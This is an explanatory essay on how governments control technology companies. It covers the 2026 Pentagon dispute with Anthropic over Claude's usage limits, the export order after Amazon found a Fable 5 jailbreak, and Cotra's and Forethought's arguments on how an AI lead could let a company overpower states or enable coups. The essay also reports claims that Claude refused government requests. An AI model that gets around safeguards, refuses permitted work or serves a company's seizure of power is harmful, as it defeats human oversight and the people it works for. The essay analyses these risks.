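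The last similarity is the most useful because it explains why ownership alone did not end dependence. Countries that nationalised their oil still needed foreign expertise to produce it. A state could similarly own a data centre but be unable to run it without Nvidia. The company's tools for building AI models are free to try, but using them in a finished service requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip per year. At that price, a state would pay $45 million a year for a centre with 10,000 chips. Its engineers would also be learning skills worth less on a competitor's chips.

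Yew and colleagues suggest measuring how much technology a country really acquires. Since its nationalisation, Aramco has scored its suppliers on the local salaries, training and research they pay for. A similar score for AI could measure whether a country's engineers can modify a model without the seller's tools, or move it to other hardware.

The evidence for the comparison is uneven. The paper's evidence on Nvidia comes mainly from the company's own blog posts from 2019 to 2025, so it documents what Nvidia tells governments much better than what its contracts with them contain. The paper warns that companies may extract data from the countries they equip, but it does not measure how much data they take.

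The paper acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, since oil companies came to buy a resource and AI companies come to sell one. That difference makes a host country's position weaker than the paper suggests. Saudi Arabia had more oil than the companies could get anywhere else, and used this to win better terms and eventually take over Aramco. A country hosting AI data centres mostly offers land, electricity and customers, which many other countries also have. If it seized the data centres, it would own machines that become outdated within a few years, whereas an oil field can produce for decades.

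AI buyers can already choose among several suppliers, an advantage that oil producers lacked. These suppliers include Chinese companies that give away capable models for anyone to run. A government that keeps such a model on its own computers can continue using it even if the developer objects.

### What governments can do about it

Csernatoni recommends that governments and companies agree in advance on when a company may provide or withdraw critical services in a crisis. She also wants international norms for technology companies in wartime, more suppliers and more domestic investment. Such an agreement would have helped in 2022, when nobody had settled whether Starlink should work near Crimea. It would have been less useful in October 2026, when a contract existed but the parties still disputed who had changed the service.

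#### Several suppliers

The Pentagon planned in 2019 to give a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion to Microsoft alone. It cancelled the plan after long legal disputes, and in 2022 it made Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle compete for up to $9 billion of work. Competition helps lower prices, but a program written for Amazon's cloud does not automatically run on Google's. To switch quickly, an agency has to build its software to run on both and regularly test moving it between them, which adds to its costs every year.

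Having four American suppliers instead of one does little to protect a foreign government against an order from Washington. Ukraine's European alternative to Starlink is Eutelsat, a French company with its own satellite network, but it is still far too small. Eutelsat had fewer than 1,000 terminals in Ukraine in April 2025 and hoped to add several thousand. The EU is building a network of about 290 satellites for €10.6 billion, but does not expect full service until around 2030.

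#### Exit clauses

Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given cloud customers the right to switch providers with no more than two months' notice. From January 12, 2027, providers may not charge them for switching. Customers who switch still have to rebuild their systems elsewhere.

In April 2025, Microsoft offered European governments another kind of clause. It promised to challenge any order to suspend their services in court, and to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost the case. A lawsuit could delay a shutdown and make it politically embarrassing. But Microsoft did not promise to defy an American court, and nobody has tested whether its partners could run the service from the backup.

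#### In-house capacity

The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has gone furthest in replacing Microsoft's office software. By late 2025 it had moved more than 40,000 mailboxes to open-source programs, which anyone may use and modify. It expected to save €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and to spend €9 million on one-off costs that year. Court staff complained of disruption during the move, and the savings figure excludes the time employees spent learning the new programs. The International Criminal Court has decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German government-owned company.

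Munich's experience shows how hard it can be for a government to stop using a company's systems. The city moved about 15,000 computers to the open-source system Linux over roughly a decade. In 2017 its council voted to return to Windows, at a cost of around €50 million, after complaints about compatibility and a change of political leadership. Email and word processing are also easier to replace than physical infrastructure. No German state could replace Amazon's data centres or Starlink's satellites by switching to open-source software.

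Song and colleagues argue that full self-sufficiency in AI is too expensive and too slow for almost every country. They recommend that governments buy access to the best foreign systems, insist that different suppliers' products work together, and keep enough computing at home for essential services such as health care and defence. Their employer, the Tony Blair Institute, has received much of its funding from the foundation of Larry Ellison, and their advice suits his company, Oracle, which sells cloud services to governments. The advice is still sensible about costs, since a computing reserve that keeps hospitals running for a month is much cheaper than copying the American AI industry.

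#### European clouds

Gaia-X, Europe's best-known attempt to build its own cloud, began as a German and French project in 2019. It admitted Amazon, Microsoft and Google as members and became a standards body. Logan judges Europe's sovereign cloud efforts unsuccessful so far. She cites Kemmerling and Trampusch, who found that European companies prefer the large American providers even where their governments want domestic ones. Hirschman made a similar point about people who earn their living from the trade. Some European governments have also used cloud projects mainly to negotiate better deals with the American companies.

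The American companies have responded with their own sovereign clouds. Amazon is investing €7.8 billion in a German one that keeps customers' data inside the EU. A French minister has called such arrangements "sovereignty-washing", because an American parent company remains subject to American law. When the European Commission invited bids for sovereign cloud services in October 2025, it offered €180 million over six years, far less than Amazon's investment. A 2025 study for the Bertelsmann Foundation, a German think tank, estimated that a full European alternative, from chips to software, would cost about €300 billion over ten years.

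## How governments overrule companies

A government with legal authority over a company can often order it to stop, even when replacing the company's systems would take years. How quickly the order works depends mainly on whether officials can act alone or must first persuade a court or a legislature.

| Tool | What the government does | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | Requires a licence before foreigners may have a product | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Under five hours from letter to shutdown |
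| Procurement ban | Stops buying a company's products, and may stop contractors from using them | Anthropic's Claude, 2026 | Agencies began the same day; the Pentagon gave itself six months |
| Licensing | Withholds a permission the company needs | Ant Group's share sale, 2020 | One day after regulators summoned its executives |
| Prosecution and fines | Penalises a breach of the law | Alibaba in China; Google's Android software in the EU | Under four months; about eleven years, including appeals |
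| Break-up | Forces a company to separate its businesses | AT&T, the American telephone monopoly | Nine years, from the lawsuit in 1974 to the split in 1984 |
| Public ownership | Buys or takes the company's shares | Northern Rock, a failing British bank, 2008 | Five days from announcement to transfer |

Governments can take companies into public ownership quickly only in unusual conditions. Northern Rock depended on emergency public loans, and Parliament passed a law to take it over. President Truman had no such law when he seized American steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court overturned the seizure within two months.

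Officials can use the first three tools without going to court, but these tools mostly stop a company from doing something. Forcing a company to provide something it has refused is harder. The Pentagon wanted to do this with Anthropic.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

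The usage policy for the Pentagon's version of Claude allowed some things that ordinary customers could not do, such as offensive cyber operations. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

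In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, one on lethal decisions and one on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

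Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's products from specified government work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

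#### The orders of February and March

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban covered Amazon, a Pentagon contractor and one of Anthropic's largest investors.

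Hegseth's order threatened Anthropic far more than losing the $200 million contract did, because many of the company's customers and suppliers also sell to the military. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $200 million in little more than a day.

Agencies acted before there was any formal designation. The personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and on the Saturday the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it. Early the next week, the Treasury announced it was dropping Anthropic, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access.

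On March 3 Hegseth signed two formal designations, each under a different law. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report, says that no American company had publicly received such a designation before. Anthropic had to challenge them separately, because challenges under one of the laws go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit).

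| | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
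| Result | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful, September 25, 2026, by two votes to one |

#### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation on March 26, and ruled against them in August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what the law allowed. She rejected a separate claim about the president's constitutional powers.

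Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, gave the government's whole rationale in a four-page memo that he wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. The government stopped relying on this theory after Anthropic showed that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

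Two pieces of evidence were especially damaging to the claim that Anthropic might sabotage American weapons. Michael's memo said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". And on March 4, two days after the date on the memo, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract to say "we are very close here", which an official who really feared sabotage would be unlikely to write.

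#### The D.C. Circuit ruling

In April, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage military procurement during a war. The United States had begun bombing Iran the day after Hegseth's announcement.

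In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. They held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but wrote that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim because, in their view, the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential.

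The majority cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests, and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Judge Lin had considered similar incidents and given them little weight. The refusals she examined occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix them. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation.

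Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In May she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach", according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. In her dissent, she wrote that Congress meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her as saying that under the majority's decision, contractors must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

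#### How far the rulings conflict

The two rulings can both be right about the statutes, because "any person" is broader than "an adversary". The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions. The rulings are much harder to reconcile on motive. Hegseth had tied the threat to contract terms before the deadline, which supports the majority, while Michael's complaint about the press supports Lin. The government may well have had both motives, but the memo lists Anthropic's speech as a reason, which makes it difficult to accept the majority's finding that the speech had no causal role.

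The majority's reading of "manipulate" also covers much ordinary business. Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud company would become a security risk by saying it will cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Contractors may still do other business with Anthropic, and the D.C. ruling does not bar civilian agencies from using Anthropic's products.

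On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse predicts that this one will probably succeed, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision by early December.

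#### Who should set limits on military use?

The government's best argument is that the president and Congress answer to voters, who can replace them if they dislike how the military uses AI, while nobody elected Amodei. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

Commanders also need to know that a system will work. Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system running on Claude would "fail to engage". Michael told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had once said officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If Anthropic did propose this for urgent operations, it was a bad idea. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may criticise the department and decline its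 business, but a supplier of critical systems should not reserve control over lawful uses. Ukraine's experience with Starlink gives this worry a practical basis.

Anthropic's best argument about weapons is that a manufacturer knows where its product fails. Engineers refuse to certify components for conditions they cannot withstand, and nobody accuses those engineers of taking over the customer's decisions. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits when it signed the contract, and it could buy from another company. Anthropic also could not withhold service during a battle, as Musk could over Crimea, because the Pentagon ran the model itself.

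The argument about surveillance is different because it would apply even if Claude worked perfectly. Federal agencies already buy Americans' location records from data brokers without a warrant. AI could combine such records into a detailed profile of almost everyone, and "all lawful uses" might permit it. Anthropic is right that the law is a weak safeguard here. But legislatures should decide how far a government may watch its citizens, and a company's contract is a poor substitute for legislation because the next supplier may not ask for the same terms.

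The government therefore has the better claim to set the rules for its own armed forces, and Anthropic has a good claim to decide what it will sell. These claims are compatible, because the Pentagon could have let the agreement end and bought another model, as Lin pointed out. The accountability argument did not require it to punish the company as well. The punishment also did not get the Pentagon what it had asked for. The court records do not show that Anthropic ever gave up the two limits.

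### The export-control order of June 2026

Relations improved in the spring because the government wanted Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April that could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human. Anthropic released it only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems first.

That programme also caused distrust. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), officials approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them foreign, and Anthropic later told the officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecoms company's access at the government's request, but the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls.

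On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It was the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5, with safeguards intended to block dangerous requests. A source close to the company told Axios, for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that nobody had objected. The government's position changed within three days:

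- On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call with White House officials about another subject. He mentioned that Amazon's researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom he told the same day.
- At about 1 p.m. on June 12 the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to the company's side. An official said they had been asking for hours.
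- At 5:21 p.m. a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived. Anthropic now needed a licence before it let any foreigner use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.
- By 10 p.m. both models were offline worldwide.

Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the letter's ban covered immigrants and some of Anthropic's own employees. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, it could comply only by cutting off everyone, including Americans, even though the letter did not order a worldwide shutdown.

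#### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. Anthropic had a stake in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert with whom it shared Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings.

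The jailbreak seemed to confirm officials' broader concern that if a simple trick could get past one safeguard, a better trick might reach everything Mythos could do. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by pausing access. The government never published its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the danger was. Based on the public information, a demand to fix the flaw within days would have been easier to justify than a ban on every foreigner.

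The legal basis was also doubtful. The Commerce Department often writes privately to chipmakers to require licences for particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests it may not have had that authority already. A customer with staff in Canada sued, while Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated.

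#### How the order ended

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. More than 100 security researchers objected that the ban was hampering defensive work, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). On June 26 Lutnick let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he lifted the controls on both models.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for releasing these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

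Anthropic also added a filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it has led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help test them, and computing power for the government's own research.

The government had therefore gained a continuing role in Anthropic's releases without passing a law or winning a lawsuit. Ten days before the order, Trump had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show new models to the government before release. After the order, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not think the process was optimal. Someone familiar with the events told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime". Companies that have seen what an official can do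 with a letter have an extra reason to keep voluntary promises, including those in September's White House accord.

#### Did Amazon cause it?

Amazon competes with Anthropic in developing AI models, but hurting Anthropic would also cost Amazon a lot of money. Amazon has invested about $13 billion in Anthropic, which has committed to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud, according to the Miami Herald. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about every leading developer's models, which suggests that he was not trying to single out Anthropic.

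Jassy raised the alarm, but there is no good evidence that he wanted an export ban. Officials might have imposed one without him, since the National Security Agency had been asking for one and at least five other companies called them about Fable 5 within a day. His call probably better explains why the order came on June 12 than why the government was willing to issue it.

The episode is still worrying because it shows how a company *could* turn the state against a competitor. Developers can find jailbreaks in each other's models, since nobody knows how to make a model immune to them. Officials who lack the time or staff to check a warning may act on it anyway, particularly if they already distrust the company. They could guard against this by having government testers reproduce the jailbreak and try it on competing models before issuing an order. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google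 have since begun drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. This would help, though they also compete with one another.

### Ant Group and Alibaba

China's government moved with similar speed against Jack Ma, the country's best-known technology businessman. Ma had founded the online retailer Alibaba and controlled Ant Group, whose Alipay app handled payments and loans for hundreds of millions of people. In late 2020, Ant was about to raise more than $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong in what would have been the largest share sale in history.

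On October 24 Ma gave a speech accusing Chinese banks of having a "pawnshop" mentality and regulators of stifling innovation. On November 2 regulators summoned him and published draft rules for online lending. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale, two days before trading was to begin. The Wall Street Journal reported that President Xi Jinping had personally made the decision.

The government then opened an antitrust investigation into Alibaba on December 24, 2020. On April 10, 2021, it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4% of its 2019 domestic sales, for pressuring merchants not to sell on competing sites. Alibaba accepted the penalty and publicly thanked the regulators. Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023.

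As with Fable 5, the authorities had a genuine concern as well as a grudge. Ant had arranged about 2.1 trillion yuan of loans but kept only around 2% of them on its own books, so banks would bear most of the losses if borrowers defaulted. Competition authorities in Europe and America also punish exclusive dealing of the kind Alibaba practised. Regulators would probably have acted earlier than two days before trading if lending had been their only concern, but the lending risk was real regardless of Ma's speech.

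The American and Chinese governments differ more in what a company can do after they stop it than in how fast they can stop it. Anthropic published its objections within hours of the June order, and it continued to sue the Pentagon while negotiating with the Commerce Department. A federal judge called part of the government's conduct "illegal and baseless". By contrast, Ma largely disappeared from public view for three months, and Alibaba could not realistically have persuaded a Chinese court that the party leadership had retaliated against him.

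### Public stakes and nationalisation

One attraction of the proposals for public stakes in AI companies is that owners can replace a company's managers, whereas regulators restrict it from outside. Another is that if AI takes over a large share of the economy's work and more income goes to the people who own it, a public fund could distribute some of that income.

How much control a stake gives depends on its terms:

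- *Passive shares* bring in dividends and capital gains. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of Intel in return for $8.9 billion, mostly from grants it had already awarded. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board in most cases.
- A *golden share* gives a veto over specified decisions. The government got one in U.S. Steel in June 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company dropped a plan to wind down work at an Illinois plant that September, after Lutnick said the government would use its veto.
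- *Voting control* lets the state choose the managers. Senator Sanders's 50% share tax would come close to this. At the $965 billion valuation that Herrera and Nolan give for Anthropic in June, half the company would be worth about $480 billion.

A small ownership stake can matter a lot when the state is already powerful. In 2021 a Chinese state body took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which gave it the right to appoint a director.

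Full nationalisation would go further. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would end up running the development of the most advanced AI, because it would not leave a technology of such military importance to start-ups. A single government project could protect its models from spies better than several companies could, and would have less reason to rush a release to beat a competitor.

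The main objection is that power would still be concentrated, but in the executive branch. The research group Forethought made this argument in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The paper concluded that merging the leading projects would probably do more harm than good, largely because it would remove the checks that separate developers place on each other and the government.

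The Anthropic dispute strengthens this objection. Hegseth could not make the company drop its two limits. If the government had controlled the board, its directors could have changed the policy at one meeting, and there might have been no lawsuit, public memo or ruling. Courts review agency actions much more closely than shareholder votes. Competition would also suffer. A government that owns half of Anthropic and a tenth of a competitor has a financial reason to favour Anthropic's bids and overlook its safety failures. Members of Parliament who held shares in the East India Company had a similar conflict of interest.

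Supporters can reply that private ownership also concentrates power, in executives whom voters cannot remove. They could also separate ownership from the president, for example by giving the shares to a fund whose trustees serve long, staggered terms. But Trump has dismissed members of several agencies that Congress meant to be independent, so such terms might not protect the trustees. A fund with non-voting shares would avoid most of the problem. It would give the public income from AI, and the government could still control dangerous products through published rules that apply to every developer.

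Cost and law are further obstacles to a government takeover. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Buying all of Anthropic at its June valuation would cost about 14% of a year's federal spending, before adding OpenAI or Google. A tax payable in shares would avoid that cost only if the courts agreed that it was a tax. Truman's court defeat over his seizure of the steel mills suggests that a president would need authorization from Congress.

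### What holds the state back

Courts limited what the government could do to Anthropic but did little to slow it. Lin's first ruling came 27 days after Trump's order and took effect a week later. The June order lasted only 18 days. A government can also invoke several laws and needs to win under only one, as the Pentagon did in September. Even a company that wins may get nothing for the business it lost. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that Anthropic could not recover these losses from the government as damages, whereas Próspera's developer can ask an international tribunal for $1.6 billion.

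Lin's rulings still removed the measure most dangerous to Anthropic, a requirement that every military contractor stop dealing with the company. Under that requirement, Anthropic might have lost its cloud suppliers and many of its customers. The government eventually conceded that Hegseth had no authority to impose it.

A government's need for a product protects the company better when the product has no substitute. Trump wrote of Claude that "we don't need it", but he gave the military six months to stop using it. By April, the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using Mythos. The Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its own work because it had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. SpaceX has been in a stronger position. When Trump threatened to cancel Musk's contracts in June 2025, officials reviewed them and concluded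 that the Pentagon and NASA could not do without most of them, according to the Wall Street Journal.

Rivalry with China pushes governments both to restrict technology companies and to ease those restrictions. US officials restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 partly because they feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services would use them. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that several outlets attributed the reversal partly to worries that foreign competitors would catch up while the models were offline, though officials did not give this as a reason. China's government has faced the same trade-off. By late 2022, Alibaba had lost more than two-thirds of its market value, and other technology companies had cut jobs and investment. In February 2025, with the economy weak and competition over AI intensifying, Xi invited Ma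 to a televised meeting with business leaders and encouraged them to expand.

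## How a lead in advanced AI could change the balance

In June 2026, the US government forced two of Anthropic's models offline, and officials did not need Claude to enforce the order. With more capable AI, governments could come to need a company's systems to enforce their orders.

A week before that order, Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, described how the leading AI company might end up beyond a government's control. Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. Her argument has five steps:

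1. AI speeds up AI research, so each generation of models helps to build the next one faster.
2. A company that is a few months ahead when this takes off soon has far more capable systems than its rivals, because each month now brings much more progress.
3. States need AI to protect themselves from AI. Software developers already use it to find flaws before attackers do, and police may one day need it to stop armed drones.
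4. If only the leader's systems are good enough, the state has to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". If the company has trained them to obey its chief executive, the state's security forces answer to somebody outside the chain of command.
5. Alternatively, the company sells its best systems to nobody and uses them to develop weapons that could threaten the US military.

The fourth step would start as delegated power, since the government would have bought the systems under a contract it could cancel. But if the army that has to enforce the cancellation runs on those systems, the company's power would be independent in practice. It would also be much greater than SpaceX's power in Ukraine, where SpaceX can ground drones but cannot fly them.

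The second step follows mostly from arithmetic. The third is convincing for software but less convincing elsewhere. A government does not need an equally capable AI to cut the power to a building, and it can keep backups offline.

### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose two companies advance at the same steady pace, with Company B three months behind Company A. A reaches the point at which AI can take over most of its research. If A then advances ten times as fast while B continues as before, B reaches the same point three months later. In that time, A makes as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace.

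In calendar time, A is still only three months ahead, because B can now speed up in the same way. But for those three months, A has systems that everybody would otherwise have expected two and a half years later. The result depends on both the lead and the speed-up:

| A's speed after the threshold | B is 1 month behind | B is 3 months behind | B is 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times the old pace | 1.7 months | 5.1 months | 10.2 months |
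| 3 times | 3 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| 10 times | 10 months | 30 months | 60 months |

The result depends heavily on several assumptions. One is that A's speed jumps to ten and stays there. If the speed doubled each month, A would gain 10 + 20 + 40 = 70 months, and if it halved each month because the easy discoveries ran out, A would gain 17.5 months.

It also assumes that AI does not help B at all before the threshold. More generally, if B is *L* months behind at the old pace and is already moving at *r* times that pace, while A moves at *s* times, the gap when B arrives is

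gap = *L* × *s* / *r*

With *r* = 2, B needs only six weeks to reach the threshold, and A's gain falls from 30 months to 15. The gap shrinks further if B hires A's researchers or steals its methods.

Finally, it is unclear how much military power 30 months of research progress would produce. The result might be a superhuman weapons designer, or a much better programmer that still needs a factory, test sites and suppliers to build anything dangerous.

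### How fast is AI research accelerating?

The best evidence on the speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing staff and examining results from unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they found that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the part due to AI at 1.7 times the historical pace.

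At that speed, a three-month lead is worth about five months, which would be enough to win customers but not to threaten a government. Cotra's argument depends on values closer to those in the bottom row of the table.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained how much researchers must have sped up to produce even a doubling. Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

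rate of discovery = √(researchers' work × computing power for experiments)

Tripling the rate of discovery with the same computing power therefore takes nine times as much work. Cotra raises this to roughly ten because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, 12, in informal polls on Slack, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence.

This model can be extended to a company that progresses ten times as fast. If algorithms normally account for half of all progress, they would have to improve 19 times as fast, which would require 19² = 361 times as much research work. If they account for two-thirds, it would require about 210 times as much. An AI assistant, however good, is unlikely to make a human researcher 200 times as productive, so a tenfold speed-up probably requires very large numbers of AI systems that do research on their own, or much more computing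 power.

Forecasters disagree about when that will happen. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project all think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of this at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers rejected.

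That experiment is good evidence against fully automated research in the middle of 2026, but it doesn't contradict METR's finding, because Anthropic's researchers still direct the work. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident about this. Outsiders cannot check METR's assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish said Anthropic did this because the evidence could show competitors how to go faster.

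#### The gap between companies

In June, Cotra wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for the previous couple of years. It is hard to tell whether they are still that close, because nobody has published a comparable study from inside OpenAI or Google. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the acceleration was only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic may be pulling ahead, but METR also suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others are.

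Two companies could sell equally good models while one of them has a much better model in-house, so comparing public products is not enough to tell whether one company has a lead. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the fastest gains came from unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October.

### How AI could help someone seize power

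A lead in AI capability does not by itself give a company power over a state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how someone might turn such a lead into that power. A coup usually needs soldiers and officials to cooperate. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson drew on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that a coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect that other soldiers will accept it. A tenth of an army can be enough to carry out a coup if the rest does nothing.

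Davidson and his co-authors think that AI much more advanced than today's would make coups easier in three ways.

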